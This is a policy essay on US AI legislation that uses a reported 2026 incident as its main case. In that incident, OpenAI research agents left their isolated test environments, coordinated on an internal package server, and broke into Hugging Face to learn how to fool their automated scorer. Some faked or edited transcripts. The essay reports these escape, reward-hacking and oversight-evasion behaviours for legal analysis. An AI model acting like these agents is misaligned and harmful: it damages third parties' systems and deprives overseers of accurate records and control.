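According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May and June, when the company started training several research models it did not plan to release. Many of the agents in training should have had no internet access and no contact with each other, but they found a way to leave messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and then to reach the internet through it. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. When the server went down in early July, the people who rebuilt it did not know that agents had been leaving messages on it. The company then went back to testing its models' hacking ability, with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

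By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. Over the next few days they used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, with one internal research model carrying out most of the intrusion. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company disclosed its part two days later, after Hugging Face had reported the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

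Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

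The intrusion fits the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario in several ways. The agents broke the rule that they should work alone and offline, and they acted far outside the scope of their tasks. Some also pursued goals that nobody had given them. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own problems to gather access and credentials that might help the group. The definition applies whether or not anyone could have stopped the agents, which avoids a difficult argument, since OpenAI began halting the test runs on the day of the alarm. People had lost control mainly in the sense that they did not know about the attack for about a week.

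The agents' behaviour probably also counts as scheming, though this is less clear. They researched ways to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale faking in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The bill requires deception of "human designers or operators", and a company lawyer could argue that the agents were only trying to fool a program. But the bill lists attempts to subvert oversight mechanisms as one form of such deception, and OpenAI's staff would rely on the same transcripts to find out what the agents had done.

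### What OpenAI would have had to do

Suppose Congress had passed the Act at the end of 2025, and the Energy Department had opened its testing programme by the spring. Suppose also that OpenAI had at least one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, making it a covered developer.

| 2026 | Event | OpenAI's duty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI trains research models it does not plan to release | Participate in the programme, and supply materials if the Secretary asks |
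| Late May | A team notices agents sending messages and reaching the internet | None to report it |
| 8 July | OpenAI is again testing hacking ability with reduced safeguards | None to get permission or to test elsewhere first |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None to notify anyone, and no fine for the incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | Supply materials if the Secretary asks |

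The ban on deploying a model before cooperating would not have applied, because OpenAI was keeping the research model in its own custody. The bill's definition of "deploy" would not cover an escape either. If a model copied its own weights to a stranger's server, the loss of control would be nearly total, but legally nobody would have deployed the model, because the developer took no action to release it.

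The wider definition of a covered developer would still have applied while OpenAI was training the models, but the department could not have requested anything without knowing about them. OpenAI could also have argued that it wasn't a covered developer, because the definition requires building a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" and it never intended to sell this one. That argument looks weak for a company that sells other models nationwide, though it might work for a laboratory that has no products yet.

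In MIRI's analysis, a member of its Technical Governance Team argued for earlier disclosure because superintelligence would threaten everyone even before its developer began using it internally.

Several other proposals go further than the Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a June 2026 House bill that would require incident reports and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced after the intrusion, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models and to report incidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Senator Maria Cantwell's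 October framework would require reports when developers lose control of autonomous agents. It also lists agents escaping from secure test environments as a risk that federal standards should address, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

Deleting the words about custody from the Risk Evaluation Act's definition of "deploy" would not close the gap by itself. OpenAI could still have joined the programme, handed over whatever the department requested, and then run the same tests in July. A duty to report serious incidents would probably have helped more. The department might then have heard in late May that agents were getting onto the internet, if the team that noticed had recognised this as serious.

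The department's tests might well have missed the problem. The agents behaved this way when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them at once, gave them access to a shared server, and set some of them impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A standardised test that gives one copy of a model a solvable task would not recreate these conditions.

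OpenAI's training records held better evidence. When the company reviewed them, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The department's power to request such information might have been more useful than the tests, if officials had known when to use it.

The Act would have been much more useful after the disclosure. Without it, Hawley had to pursue the facts by letter. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that he sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation. METR and Redwood had more access, but at OpenAI's invitation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the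 company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the earlier behaviour in training.

Under the Act, the Energy Department could have demanded the model and its training data, with the daily fine as the penalty for refusing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside investigators need: the ability to run the models, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. The Act would provide most of this, but it doesn't mention interviews, and the department would have to show that transcripts were "necessary to carry out the program".

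### A capable model just under the threshold

Now take a company that trains a model using slightly fewer than 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb for the main training run of a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are essentially the model's weights and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would need

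6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

The company would have no duties to the department for this model. If it used 42 trillion tokens instead, the total would be about 1.01 × 10^26, and all of the Act's duties would apply. Five per cent more text is unlikely to change the model's abilities much. Any numerical threshold has this problem, and a company that dislikes the programme could deliberately stay just below the threshold.

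Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a model is above the threshold. For example, OpenAI describes the model behind the intrusion as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", which does not reveal how many operations were used to train it. The bill has no procedure for a company to certify that a model is below the threshold.

A bigger problem is that training is only one source of a system's abilities. OpenAI reports that the agents driving the intrusion used an extremely large amount of computation to reason through their tasks. Their message board also let them pool discoveries and computing power, so together they could do far more than any one of them alone. Because the threshold counts only the computation used in training, the Act would miss a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, even though a thousand cooperating agents running on that model might be more dangerous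 than a single copy of a model the Act covers.

A developer could also train a large model, keep it in-house, and use its outputs to train a smaller one. This technique, called distillation, can pass on much of the larger model's ability with far fewer operations. The bill doesn't say whether the operations used to train the larger model count towards the smaller one's total. If they don't, the developer would still have to participate in the programme because of the larger model, but could release the smaller one even if it refused.

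The threshold can also catch companies that pose little danger. Someone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use is a covered developer, so a small firm that adapts a very large open-source model could face the same duties and minimum fine as the company that trained it.

Still, the sponsors had reasons to choose a fixed number. A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it begins, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. A number also leaves less room for dispute than a phrase like "dangerous capabilities". The sponsors were probably wrong, though, to require a new law to change the number.

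A fixed threshold could become outdated before the Act's seven-year programme ends. If developers halved the operations needed for a given level of ability every year, a system that needed 4 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would need 5 × 10^25 in 2029, half the Act's threshold.

### A harmless bug

The third case is a calendar assistant whose developer tells it to book 30-minute meetings. Because of a bug, it sometimes books 45-minute ones. Nobody is hurt, and an engineer fixes the problem in an afternoon.

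On a literal reading, this is a loss-of-control scenario because the assistant behaved contrary to its instructions and departed from a rule that its designers had set. A court might read the other items more narrowly, to cover only harmful behaviour, because the catch-all about harm to humanity covers a system that "otherwise" behaves unpredictably and harmfully. That word suggests that the sponsors had harmful behaviour in mind throughout. The ordinary meaning of "loss of control" also supports the narrower reading, but the bill's wording does not require it.

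The developer would face no penalty or reporting duty for the bug, because the Act attaches neither to incidents. The definition's breadth is a bigger problem for the testing. The department must collect data on how likely each system is to cause adverse incidents, and every language model sometimes disobeys an instruction. An assistant that does so once in 10,000 conversations and has a million conversations a day would produce 100 loss-of-control scenarios a day. A count that mixes these with attempts to disable a shutdown mechanism would be a poor measure of danger. Sensible testers would grade incidents by severity, but the bill doesn't require it.

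The definition would cause more trouble in a stronger law. If Congress used it in a bill requiring companies to report every loss-of-control scenario within three days, officials would receive an enormous number of reports about trivial errors. A drafter could fix this by requiring that the behaviour risk serious harm, or that the people in charge be unable to correct it promptly. The second requirement would also bring the definition closer to the advocates' original warning.

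### Cooperation and approval

A developer complies with the Act by cooperating, whatever the tests find. Reporters have often missed this. Nextgov mentions safety criteria that the bill does not contain and says the fine applies to each day that a system operates "without government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* says developers would submit information for "testing and approval before deployment". In its April 2026 survey, Reason went further, claiming that Hawley wants developers to submit models "for potential nationalization before they're granted permission" to release them. The bill does not give the department the power to approve releases or to nationalize models.

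Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* is more accurate. It says developers above a computing threshold must participate and submit their models for testing before release. The sponsors' press release, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, also refers to submitting "product information" before deployment.

The bill gives the department no formal power to veto a model's release, so Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Reason, was wrong in that sense to call it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". But a Secretary who wanted to delay a release might be able to do so. The bill sets no deadline for testing and no procedure for confirming that a developer has complied. Officials could keep requesting more material, and the developer could not lawfully release the model until it had supplied everything. The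 requests must be necessary to the programme, and a court could enforce that limit. But a company might prefer to postpone a launch rather than litigate while fines of at least $1 million a day accumulate.

### Objections and replies

Reason's main objection is economic. It argues that the Act would make developers spend time and money on precautions instead of on keeping America's lead in AI. It also argues that fewer people will want to advance the technology if the government can take any company whose product is too good.

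The first cost is probably modest for companies that can afford to train such models. They would have to prepare materials, work with testers and protect the weights they hand over, but the Act would not require them to redesign anything. A small firm that modifies a large open-source model has a stronger complaint. The department could not nationalise a company itself, but an investor might worry about the government having a written plan to do so. Supporters could answer that a government that expected superintelligence soon would consider drastic measures anyway, and would do better to think them through beforehand.

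Chemical Facility Security News, a blog about chemical plant security rules, raises more practical problems. It calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme without new funding and points out that no clause forbids the department from regulating AI. The second concern seems overstated, because a federal agency needs authority from Congress to regulate, and a bill doesn't grant that authority just by not forbidding regulation.

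According to the blog, the bill also doesn't stop the department from sharing companies' information, either on its own initiative or in response to public records requests under the Freedom of Information Act. That law already exempts trade secrets and properly classified material, so a competitor could not simply request a model's weights. Sharing within the government is a more serious concern, because each additional copy gives foreign spies another target. A short confidentiality clause would address much of this, and its absence is surprising.

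The lack of new funding may be the strongest of these objections. Congress could still fund the programme through a separate spending bill, as it often does, but good testing is expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate part of one incident. OpenAI donated at least some of those credits, and the researchers still had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The Energy Department would have to test every advanced system, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. If Congress provided no money, the department could formally meet its obligations with fairly shallow tests.

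The MIRI author accepts that the Act would not prevent the premature development of superintelligence, but defends it as a first step that would show that the government can make evaluation mandatory, build technical expertise among officials, and set a precedent for imposing costs on AI development, "even small ones". The value of that step depends on timing. The department's first plan would reach Congress almost a year after enactment, and Congress would then need to pass another law. That schedule is reasonable if systems that could escape control are ten years away, but if they are two years away, the first step might be most of what the government manages in time.

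The author also criticizes the Act for ignoring superintelligence built abroad, and proposes that the department's plan explain how the United States could get assurance about developers in other countries, most likely through agreements it could verify. Reason also worries about foreign competition but concludes instead that America should burden its own companies less. The disagreement depends largely on what one expects superintelligence to do. Slowing down at home looks reckless if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, but winning the race would not help if nobody could control it.

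Hawley and Blumenthal defended their bill in a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, which Solender quotes. They wrote that incidents of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the agents' ability to damage computer infrastructure, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The intrusion is good evidence for the second claim, because it began during a company's own evaluation and the company took more than a week to notice. That doesn't show the bill would have prevented the intrusion, but the existing alternative was weaker. The accord that AI executives signed with Trump that September relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

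### The coalition's demands

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had backed Hawley's testing bill, wrote to the Senate with 19 other organisations and five individuals on 16 September 2026. The signatories included safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as an individual. The letter (ARI, 2026) does not mention the Risk Evaluation Act. It lists demands that the signatories call a minimum for any federal AI framework.

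They wanted the government, rather than companies, to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". The Act makes only cooperation binding, so it does not do this.

The signatories also asked for mandatory, independent and transparent evaluations before companies deploy models, "both internally and externally". The Act does better on this request, because it makes participation mandatory and assigns the testing to a department that does not depend on the developer. But it requires outside assessments only where feasible, much of the testing would be classified, and a company could use a model internally without any evaluation. The gap for internal use matters most to the signatories' argument, because they complained that companies had not been fully open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models".

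Finally, they wanted Congress to set a strong federal minimum and let states go beyond it. The Act's minimum is fairly weak, but the bill has no preemption clause, so it would not itself displace stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the same week, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

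## Bills on corporate misconduct and liability

The Risk Evaluation Act would fine developers for refusing to cooperate, but it would not make them pay for what their AI systems did. Hawley has sponsored other bills that come closer to doing so. On the day he introduced the Risk Evaluation Act, he also joined Durbin on a product liability bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). Two months earlier, he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill on the use of personal data and creative work, the U.S. Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025). In November 2025, he and Warner introduced a bill on reporting job losses, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). In October 2026, less than three months after the Hugging Face intrusion, he and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals with hacking by AI agents.

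| Bill | Duty | Trigger | Who may sue or enforce | Remedy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Design with care, warn of risks, keep promises, don't sell dangerously defective systems | A breach or a defect causes harm | Individuals, classes of individuals, state and US attorneys general | Damages, injunctions, legal costs, some civil penalties | Misconduct; partly loss of control |
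| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Get consent before using someone's data or copyrighted work | Use without consent | The individual | Damages with a $1,000 minimum, punitive damages, injunctions, legal costs | Misconduct; partly content |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Report AI's effects on jobs every quarter | AI-related layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts or retraining | Labor Department collects the reports | None stated | Residual |
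| AI Agent Accountability Act | Don't run agents recklessly; build in reasonable safeguards | An agent hacks, and the company had the required knowledge | Prosecutors, state and US attorneys general | Criminal penalties, civil liability, injunctions | Misconduct; partly loss of control |

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so people could sue an AI developer much as they would sue the maker of a faulty car. The bill has no computing threshold, and its definition of an AI system includes almost any software that makes predictions or decisions, so it would cover a calendar assistant as well as every frontier model. The definition also allows for systems whose objectives were defined by a machine, which avoids the Risk Evaluation Act's awkward reference to "human-defined objectives."

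A developer is liable if the claimant shows that any of the following was more likely than not:

- **Negligent design.** The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system, and this caused the harm.
- **Inadequate warnings.** The developer did not take reasonable care to give instructions or warn of foreseeable risks, and this caused the harm.
- **Broken warranty.** The developer made a specific promise about the system, the system did not live up to it, and harm followed.
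- **Dangerous defect.** The system was unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, even if the user misused it in some foreseeable way, and the defect caused the harm.

Harm includes injury, death, damage to other property, financial loss, damage to reputation and serious emotional distress.

Someone who alleges a defective design normally has to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, but the bill makes an exception for a design that is "manifestly unreasonable". It also lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects usually cause, without proof of exactly what went wrong. This especially helps plaintiffs in AI cases, because nobody can point to a faulty line of code in a system whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training.

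The dangerous-defect ground is much stricter. The developer owes damages even if it "exercised all possible care", a standard that lawyers call strict liability.

The bill comes closest to the warning about loss of control in its definition of a system's design, which includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". This makes it hard for a developer to argue that only the system's behaviour was bad and its design was fine. But the phrase applies to "the usual result" of development, so a company could claim that the result was not usual if its agents did something only when a thousand of them shared a server.

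Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General may sue in federal court. They can seek damages, injunctions and their legal costs, and the US Attorney General can also seek civil penalties. The bill does not list companies among those who may sue, so Hugging Face would apparently have had no claim of its own, though its individual users might have. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, because the bill defines a claimant to include corporations and one of its headings refers to harm to a "business or consumer".

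Two other clauses affect who pays. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the claimant can hold the deployer (whoever used or operated the system) liable in its place. The bill also voids contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. This would matter in practice because, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one of the biggest makers of agents has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

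The Act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this could raise due process concerns. The Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections.

Even though it applies retroactively, the Act would probably not have made OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face intrusion. The test for a defective design and the dangerous-defect ground both depend on the system's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and OpenAI had not sold or distributed the research model that carried out most of the attack. The Risk Evaluation Act has the same gap for systems that a company uses only internally.

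Under the sorting rule, negligent design and inadequate warnings are misconduct provisions. Breach of warranty fits best in the same category, although a company can break a promise it made in good faith. The dangerous-defect ground is also partly a loss-of-control provision, because under it a developer might owe damages for a runaway agent even after taking every precaution, which a negligence rule would not require. It is only partly one because it applies equally to a diagnostic tool that misses tumours.

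The sponsors seem to have had harms other than loss of control in mind. The bill's findings say that AI shifts decisions from people to software, "often without direct human oversight", but their example is teenagers who died after using chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, uses the same example and blames companies that rush products to market.

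The bill may also change the law less than its sponsors suggest. Dickinson Wright notes that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward under existing law. The bill would mainly spare later claimants from arguing, state by state, that software is a product.

### The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act

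Axios' *Hawley, Blumenthal introduce AI protection bill* (2025) reports that the senators' data bill followed a hearing at which Hawley accused Meta, OpenAI and others of pirating protected works on a vast scale. The bill would require anyone who wants to use a person's covered data to get that person's "express, prior consent".

Covered data is nearly anything that could be linked to an individual, such as location records, browsing history or biometric information, as well as any copyrighted material that an individual created. Using this data includes training a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other media) and generating material that imitates the data. The bill would also cover a company that sells personal data but has no AI.

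Under the consent rules, a company can't hide its request in the terms of service or obtain consent by deception. It can't require users of a product to give up more data than the product needs. If it plans to share data with other companies, it must name each of them in a separate notice.

Only the individual may sue under the bill, in state or federal court, and agreements to use private arbitration or give up class actions would not be enforceable. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, published by Senator Hawley's office, Blumenthal defends the right to sue by arguing that people should not have to rely on government enforcement alone. A successful claimant recovers the greatest of actual losses, three times the profit from the misuse, and $1,000. The court may also grant an injunction and award legal costs and punitive damages, which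 punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim.

The $1,000 minimum could amount to a great deal of money. If a developer trained on the work of a million writers without asking them, and none could prove a loss or trace a profit, it would still owe

1,000,000 × $1,000 = $1 billion

before any punitive damages. AI companies now defend such training mainly as fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The law firm Miller Canfield says the bill would make that defence effectively meaningless, because the new claim would depend on consent.

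Nearly all of the bill is a misconduct provision, because it is based on the unlawful taking of data. The part about generating imitations is also a content provision, since it depends on what the system produces. Nothing in the bill addresses loss of control. A developer could license all its training data and still build a system that resists shutdown, and it could violate the bill even with a model that always obeys instructions.

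The bill has one odd overlap with loss of control. If an agent copied personal files from a stranger's server, the people whose information was in those files might have a claim against the company running the agent, because the bill does not require intent. The company would argue that it had not appropriated anything itself.

### The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

This bill is the weakest of the four. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, publicly traded companies and federal agencies would tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. Employers would report only changes for which they judged AI to be a substantial reason. The department would have another 30 days to publish the data and send a report to Congress. It would also write regulations specifying which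 private companies must report.

The bill has no penalty for failing to report and no right to sue. It also has no audit procedure to catch an employer that blames a weak economy for job losses caused by AI. Hawley's stated aim is only to find out what is happening. In a release from Senator Warner's office (2025), Hawley cites projections that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within five years.

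The bill belongs in the residual class because an employer who replaces staff with AI has usually chosen to, and the AI is doing what the employer wants.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The AI Agent Accountability Act is much harder to classify. Hawley and Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026, the day after Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI. According to MeriTalk, the bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and has separate rules for operators and developers.

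An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an AI agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. The law does not usually treat software as having a state of mind, so the recklessness is presumably the operator's. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences. Murphy says the heads of large AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time".

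The existing hacking law is poorly suited to agents that act on their own. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not use the current statute for such cases. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argued the opposite at the Senate hearing, saying that reports on the intrusion would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

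Other laws offer partial answers. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) explains that a California statute stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The statute removes a defence but does not itself create liability, so a plaintiff still needs grounds to sue. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman.

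Suppose two companies run the same agent, and both know it can find and exploit unknown software flaws. One gives the agent open internet access and does not monitor it. The other isolates it, monitors it continuously and investigates every alarm, but the agent finds a flaw in the isolation that no expert knew about. Each agent then breaks into a hospital's computers and does the same damage. The bill would probably make the first company liable but not the second. Both events would be loss-of-control scenarios under the Risk Evaluation Act.

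The bill is therefore clearly a misconduct provision. It should also be labeled a loss-of-control provision, for the same reason as the invented clause about a disabled shutdown control. The case for that label is weaker here because an agent may hack on a criminal's instructions, whereas a system that disables its shutdown control is always escaping control to some extent.

The bill also covers only one way control can fail, which is an agent entering a computer without permission. An agent could secretly plant flaws in code its owner asked it to write, or sabotage safety research assigned to it, without any unauthorized access.

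Still, the bill might have covered OpenAI's conduct in July, which the AI LEAD Act would not. MeriTalk's account mentions no limit to systems that a company has sold or released. OpenAI also had every reason to know what its models could do, because it was measuring their hacking ability. The main question in court would probably have been whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the missed warnings would have been strong evidence that they weren't.

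### The argument that liability prevents loss of control

These bills mostly deal with harm after it has happened, but their sponsors also expect them to prevent it. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, Durbin says that letting victims sue "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". Hawley has made the same prediction about companies that train agents. If they are right, a misconduct provision could prevent loss of control even if it doesn't mention loss of control.

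The argument needs three premises:

1. Developers can foresee that their systems may do harmful things that nobody intended.
2. They can prevent this at a tolerable cost.
3. If they don't prevent it, they will have to pay for the damage.

If all three hold, then preventing the harm is cheaper than paying for it, and a company that wants to make money will prevent it. More precisely, suppose a precaution costs *c* and reduces the yearly probability of an accident from *p* to *q*. If the company would have to pay *L* after an accident, the precaution is worth buying when

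*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

For society, it is worth buying when *c* < (*p* − *q*) × *H*, where *H* is the total harm. The two conditions match when *L* = *H*, which means the company pays for all the harm it causes.

An advantage of this approach over government testing is that officials don't need to work out which precautions are best, because the developer knows the system better and has a reason to find out. The approach also requires no computing threshold, so a developer whose model took slightly fewer than 10^26 operations to train would have the same reason to be careful as one whose model took slightly more.

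#### Can developers foresee the behaviour?

Hacking by AI agents is now mostly foreseeable. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that the first company whose agents hacked could plead ignorance, but that after several incidents, companies can no longer say they didn't know their products were capable of it. Researchers had warned for years that systems would find unintended ways to score well, and OpenAI's training records contained signs of trouble.

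A developer can foresee a general danger more easily than a particular accident. It may know that agents sometimes cheat without foreseeing that hundreds of them will coordinate through a server for software packages. Courts usually don't require foresight that detailed, but the more novel the failure, the better the developer's defence. Loss of control over a far more capable system might be very novel, which would strengthen that defence.

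Scheming makes the problem worse, because a developer whose model hides its abilities may honestly believe the model is harmless. The AI Agent Accountability Act covers what a developer had "reason to know", which is broader than what the developer actually knew, but a developer that has been successfully deceived could have no such reason.

A rule based on knowledge can also discourage companies from testing their models, because thorough, documented tests create evidence that a prosecutor could later use against them. The "reason to know" standard reduces the incentive to avoid testing but doesn't remove it, since a court may decide that any competent developer would have run the tests.

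If both the Risk Evaluation Act and the AI LEAD Act were law, an Energy Department report that a model schemes would be strong evidence that its developer had foreseen the risk. The report would not be binding, but ignoring it could be very expensive for the developer. However, some of the testing would be classified, so victims might struggle to obtain the evidence.

#### Can they prevent it at a tolerable cost?

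Some precautions against the July intrusion seem fairly easy. OpenAI could have told the engineers who rebuilt the server about the agents' messages, or kept staff watching while it tested hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The threat of a large judgment would probably make a company more attentive to such precautions.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the Senate hearing that agents now work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Companies use other AI systems to monitor them. That may work well, but buying more monitors won't help much if they share the agents' flaws.

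If advocates are right about misalignment, the only reliable precaution for the systems that worry them most is not to build them, which would cost a company most of its future business. Under the AI LEAD Act, the lack of a safe design could even help the defendant. A claimant who has to identify a reasonable alternative design will struggle if no safe design exists, unless a court decides that building the system at all was manifestly unreasonable.

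Strict liability is the natural response. A developer that has to pay even for accidents it couldn't have prevented has a reason to build fewer dangerous systems, or to wait until someone learns how to make them safe. The dangerous-defect ground in the AI LEAD Act might create this incentive for products a company sells, but the AI Agent Accountability Act would not, because liability under it depends on missing safeguards.

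#### Will they pay for the damage?

A company can avoid paying for harm its AI system causes if victims don't learn that an AI system harmed them, or whose system it was. In May 2026, hundreds of malicious packages flooded the software registry RubyGems, and outside researchers only later connected the attack to OpenAI's agents, according to Dickinson Wright. A company may also shift the cost to customers by contract, or be a foreign firm with no assets in the United States. The AI LEAD Act addresses the last two problems by limiting such contracts and barring foreign developers from deploying AI systems in the country until they appoint a US representative to receive lawsuits.

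The Act does not address harms too large for anyone to pay for. If an AI system caused human extinction, no court or claimant would remain, so the developer would face no liability. Executives would also die, which gives them a personal reason for caution, but that reason exists without any liability law and does not make them take everyone else's deaths into account.

### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

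Well short of extinction, the firm's bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its agents escape control and cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is

0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion a year.

Since the company can't pay more than it has, its expected liability is only

0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion a year.

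Now suppose a precaution would cost $2 billion a year and cut the chance of disaster in half.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster each year | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 percentage points |
| Expected harm | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected liability | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |

The precaution is a bargain for society, which avoids $5 billion in expected harm for $2 billion. The company would save only $0.25 billion in expected liability, so a company that cared only about profit would not buy it. Strict liability does not change this result, because the company still can't pay more than $50 billion. For liability to make the precaution worthwhile, the company would need to have at least

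$2 billion ÷ 0.005 = $400 billion

at stake. The largest AI companies might be worth that much on paper, but much of the value would disappear on the day of the disaster.

The AI LEAD Act's rule on insolvent developers would make some more money available for damages. Customers who deployed a system could be liable for what its developer could not pay, so they would have reason to examine the system carefully before buying it. Their right to recover the money from the developer would be worth little once the developer was bankrupt. The rule would not help when a company runs its own system internally, because the developer and the deployer are the same firm.

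Another answer is prison, which an executive can't escape through bankruptcy. Murphy emphasises this, and an executive might well take a small chance of prison more seriously than a small chance that the company fails. But courts rightly require proof of personal fault before imprisoning anyone, so the threat does little when a disaster happens despite reasonable safeguards.

### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

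In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a more ambitious solution. He argues that because courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe, they should collect them earlier, when a smaller accident shows that a developer was risking something much worse. The developer would pay punitive damages in proportion to the larger risk, on top of compensation. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement. He would also require developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance.

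The same example shows how this would work. Suppose the flaw that might cause the disaster also produces smaller accidents. There is a 50% chance of one each year, each does $100 million in damage, and the precaution would halve that chance too. The company's expected liability for the disaster is $9.5 billion a year less than the expected harm. To make up the difference, a court would have to add punitive damages of

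$9.5 billion ÷ 0.5 = $19 billion

to each small accident. The company can afford this, and its incentives now change completely. The precaution would reduce its expected payments for small accidents by about $4.8 billion a year, and for the disaster by another $0.25 billion, so it would gladly spend the $2 billion.

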